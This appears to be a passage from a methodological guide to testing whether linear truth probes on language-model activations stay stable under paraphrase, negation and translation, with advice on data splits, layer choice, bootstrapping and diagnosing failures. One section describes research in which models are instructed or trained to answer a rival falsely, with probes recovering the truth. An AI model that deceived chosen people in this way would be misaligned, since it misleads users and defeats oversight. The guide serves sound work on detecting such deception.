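All versions of a fact, including its false counterpart, should be kept together, in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise, a probe that has memorised which names go together can seem more stable under paraphrase, and less stable under negation, than it really is. Bao and colleagues tested probes on negations of facts that were also in the training set, so memorisation may have contributed to some of the failures they found.

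Researchers should also choose the layer without looking at the test data, particularly because a probe can reverse on negated statements at one layer and work on them a few layers later. Bao and colleagues chose each model's layer using affirmative, negated and compound statements, so their choice drew on forms they later tested. This may have made transfer look easier.

Searching many layers produces some good scores by chance. To measure this, Vicidomini randomly swapped the "true" and "false" labels within each of 45 pairs of statements and repeated the whole analysis, including the search for the best of 29 layers. Over 200 repetitions, the best AUROC averaged 0.588, and 5% of the repetitions exceeded 0.664. The AUROC with the real labels was 0.938, far above any score from the randomly swapped labels. With so few pairs, a best-layer score of 0.62 would have been consistent with chance.

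The tester also needs to fix the sign of the direction, the cut-off and any conversion of scores into probabilities before the test. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) describes probes that predict whether a model's answers to medical questions are correct. The researchers set aside some textbook-style questions, used half of them to work out how to convert the probes' scores into probabilities, and checked the probabilities on the other half. Across three other styles of writing, the probes' AUROC was on average 0.095 lower than in the textbook style.

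### Hold out a whole kind of change

A test can be new to a probe in several ways, and some are more demanding than others.

| New in the test | Example | What a pass helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Statements about Baghdad after training on Lima | The probe memorised its training facts |
| Wordings | "isn't in" after training on "is not in" | The probe depends on one sentence template |
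| A kind of change | French after training only on English | The probe is stable only under changes it was trained on |

Dividing sentences at random usually tests none of these properly. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, a probe trained on two sentence templates reached an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.98 on two others. The new templates required the same reasoning as the old ones, so this test was easier than one with a new kind of change. The main set of claims in *Social Priors* has one claim per scenario, written in five ways, so it tests new wordings but not new claims. A separate set of nine facts per scenario tests new claims.

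The last row matters most for evidence of belief. CCS trains a probe to be consistent under negation, so finding that consistency afterwards on similar sentences is weak evidence. It is also weak evidence for a probe trained on labelled affirmative and negated statements, because that probe has learned to reverse its reading when "not" appears.

Processing the readings afterwards can also produce consistency. Imel and Qi replaced each probability with

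r(x) = ½[p(x) + 1 − p(not x)]

and used 1 − r(x) for the negation. The two values add up to 1 whatever numbers go into the formula, including random ones.

A stability test is fairer if the probe's training data includes negation, because affirmative statements alone can't separate the general truth direction from the one that reverses under negation. One can train the probe on plain English statements with and without "not", then test it on French and on English sentences that reverse the meaning in other ways, such as "Lima lies outside Peru".

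### Measure single facts

AUROC depends only on ranking, so it can stay at 1 in French even if every true statement falls below the cut-off there.

Measures for single facts reveal such changes. Here are invented readings for two true statements, "Lima is in Peru" and "Mâcon is in France":

| | Lima | Mâcon |
|---|---|---|
| First wording | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| Second wording | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| Third wording | 0.88 | 0.44 |
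| French | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| First wording, negated | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Standard deviation of the first four | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Verdicts on the first four | true every time | true twice, false twice |
| Negation error | 0.16 | 0.06 |

The negation error measures how far the readings on a statement x and its negation are from adding up to 1:

negation error = |p(x) + p(not x) − 1|

For Lima, the negation error is |0.94 + 0.22 − 1| = 0.16. Mâcon has a smaller negation error, but the probe's verdict on it changes with the wording, so neither measure can replace the other.

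The readings on equivalent sentences help to interpret the negation error. For Lima, they range from 0.86 to 0.94. If negation caused no more variation than rewording, the negated statement should get between 0.06 and 0.14. It gets 0.22, which suggests that negation has an additional effect. Imel and Qi made a similar comparison and found that their models' negation errors were two to ten times as large as the changes from paraphrasing.

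#### Spread within and between facts

The standard deviation of a probe's readings across equivalent wordings of one fact measures how much wording affects them. This spread should be judged against how much the average reading varies between facts. If the typical spread within a fact is 0.05 and the facts' averages have a standard deviation of 0.40, wording matters little. If the averages have a standard deviation of only 0.06, rewording a sentence changes the reading almost as much as switching to another fact. The comparison also identifies a probe that gives 0.5 to everything, because its readings don't vary within facts or between them.

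It is also useful to calculate the spread from the raw scores, because the logistic function that turns them into readings compresses differences near 0 and 1. The four readings for Mâcon cover a range of 0.32, four times the range for Lima, but the underlying scores cover 1.34 for Mâcon and 0.94 for Lima, a ratio of only 1.4. Much of the apparent difference in stability therefore comes from Lima's readings being closer to 1.

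#### Facts whose verdict changes

The share of facts whose verdict changes in at least one form is easy to understand, but it grows with the number of forms, so results are comparable only when tests use the same number. Yu and colleagues measured this share for models' answers, using paraphrases from a generator trained to provoke mistakes. Llama-3.1-8B failed on 24% of the SimpleQuestions questions it had originally answered correctly when given one paraphrase of each, and failed at least once on 57% when given five. If every question had been equally fragile and the failures independent, the second figure would have been about 74%, so some questions were more fragile than others. For negated statements, researchers should replace the reading p with 1 − p before comparing verdicts. Directional consistency, the share of correct English verdicts that stay correct in translation, is a similar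 measure.

#### Averaging the negation error

A negation test should average the absolute differences between 1 and the sum of the probabilities for a claim and its negation, because errors in opposite directions would otherwise cancel out. On 48 real claims, Imel and Qi found that Qwen3-4B's probabilities for a claim and its negation added up to 1.19 on average, an excess of 0.19, while the average absolute error was 0.33. Among claims that fact-checkers had refuted, the average excess was only 0.02, but the average absolute error was 0.29. The signed average is still useful because a value far from zero shows that the readings on statements and their negations are too high or too low overall.

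For compound statements, the equivalent measure is how far the reading on the whole statement falls outside the limits set by the readings on its parts. Accuracy and the wording floor belong alongside all these measures, because a stable probe may still be useless.

### Resample facts, not sentences

Ten versions of one fact don't provide as much information as ten separate facts. If a test has N sentences, with m versions of each fact, and readings on versions of the same fact have a correlation of ρ, the sentences are worth about

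N / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones for estimating an average. With 100 facts, ten versions of each and a correlation of 0.8, the 1,000 sentences are worth about 122.

*Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people in their answers, shows how much a p-value can depend on whether related answers are treated as independent. Models named someone in 66 of 180 answers to English questions and 28 of 180 answers to translations. A test that treated all 360 answers as independent gave a p-value of 0.0000073. But the answers came from only nine pairs of questions, and a test that treated each pair as one observation gave 0.095.

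The bootstrap is a simple way to calculate an interval when a test set contains several versions of each fact. Researchers draw facts at random, with replacement, until they have as many as they started with, keeping all the versions of each fact together. They then recalculate the measure and repeat the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results gives the interval. Imel and Qi resampled their 48 claims 10,000 times and got an interval of 0.29 to 0.36 for the average negation error. Treating their 7,680 responses as independent would have made the interval too narrow.

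This interval covers only the uncertainty from the choice of test facts, for one trained probe. Retraining the probe on different facts, or from different random starting points for CCS, shows how much the result depends on training. Neither method shows how the probe would perform on kinds of wording missing from the test.

### Find the cause of a failure

Several faults can produce the same failed test, and a different follow-up helps to identify each one.

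| Possible cause | Follow-up | Result that supports this cause |
|---|---|---|
| The probe found a narrow direction | Retrain it on a mixture of original and altered statements, then test it on new facts | One direction works on both forms |
| The layer is too early | Repeat the test at every layer | The original training method works at a later layer |
| The model doesn't separate truth in this form | Train a new probe on the altered statements only, and ask the model about them | The new probe and the model's answers both fail |
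| The model holds different views in the two forms | Ask it about each fact in both forms | Its answers change on the same facts as the readings |
| The test items are not equivalent | Have people check the items again | The failures disappear after faulty items are removed |

Starting with the last row takes the least effort. The people checking should see a mixture of passed and failed items without knowing which are which. If they look only at failures, they will remove faulty items that lowered the probe's score and keep those that raised it.

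The AUROC on the altered statements narrows down the other causes. If it is still high but many verdicts have changed, the readings have probably shifted together, so the cut-off is wrong for them. If it is near 0, the activations separate true from false statements, so a narrow direction or an early layer is more likely than missing information. An AUROC near 0.5 is compatible with every row.

#### Is the direction too narrow?

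Comparing a frozen probe with a retrained one is informative only if the retrained probe has suitable training data. *The Truth Was Never Gone* gave Llama-3.1-8B a secret number, 0 or 1, and used 14 versions of instructions to answer truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Probes retrained on each version's ally conversations varied widely on the rival conversations, with AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000, while a single frozen probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. With one version, both probes classified new ally conversations perfectly, but on the same rival conversations the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe scored 0.986. The information was still available in the rival conversations, but the retrained probe had learned a direction that reversed there.

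The opposite happened in a harder version of the game, where a model had to work out the secret number by comparing two quantities. A probe trained on the easier game and then frozen fell to 0.282, while one retrained on the harder game reached 1.000. Reporting both scores guards against either mistake.

Training on mixed data can show that one direction works on both forms. In the original game, with a Gemma model trained to deceive rivals, final-layer probes trained only on ally conversations scored about 0.006 on rival conversations, while probes trained on both scored 1.000. The mixed training set was about twice as large, so a stricter comparison would use equal numbers of examples.

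Researchers can also calculate the weighted cosine, which is the correlation between the old and new probes' scores on the altered statements. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) reports that this correlation accounted for more than 93% of the variation in transfer in every condition tested, including three models, a range of layers and tasks unrelated to truth. If the new probe works but its scores barely correlate with the old probe's, the old probe was reading a direction that doesn't separate true statements from false ones in the altered form.

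#### Has the model changed its view?

A change in a probe's reading shouldn't count as a probe failure when the model's own answer changes too. Yu and colleagues paraphrased SimpleQuestions questions once each, and even GPT-5 then gave wrong answers to about 10% of those it had originally answered correctly. If a probe tracked the model's beliefs, its readings on those facts might also change.

The probe's readings have to be compared with the model's answers fact by fact. Suppose the model answers that Mâcon is in France when asked in the first wording, but that it isn't when asked in the third. The invented readings of 0.71 and 0.44 would then match its answers. If it consistently answers that Mâcon is in France, the probe is more likely at fault. Asking each question several times helps to separate a real change in the model's answers from chance variation. When Imel and Qi tested Llama-3.2-3B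 with the relevant evidence in the prompt, the negation error was 0.184 for individual answers and 0.168 when they averaged 80 answers to each question, so chance explained little of it.

Readings near 0.5 are especially ambiguous because, as *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* points out, they could mean that the model is uncertain or that the probe can't distinguish true from false. If a new probe gives confident and correct readings on unseen facts in the same form, the original probe was probably too weak. If the new probe also stays near 0.5 and the model's answers are split, the model is probably uncertain.
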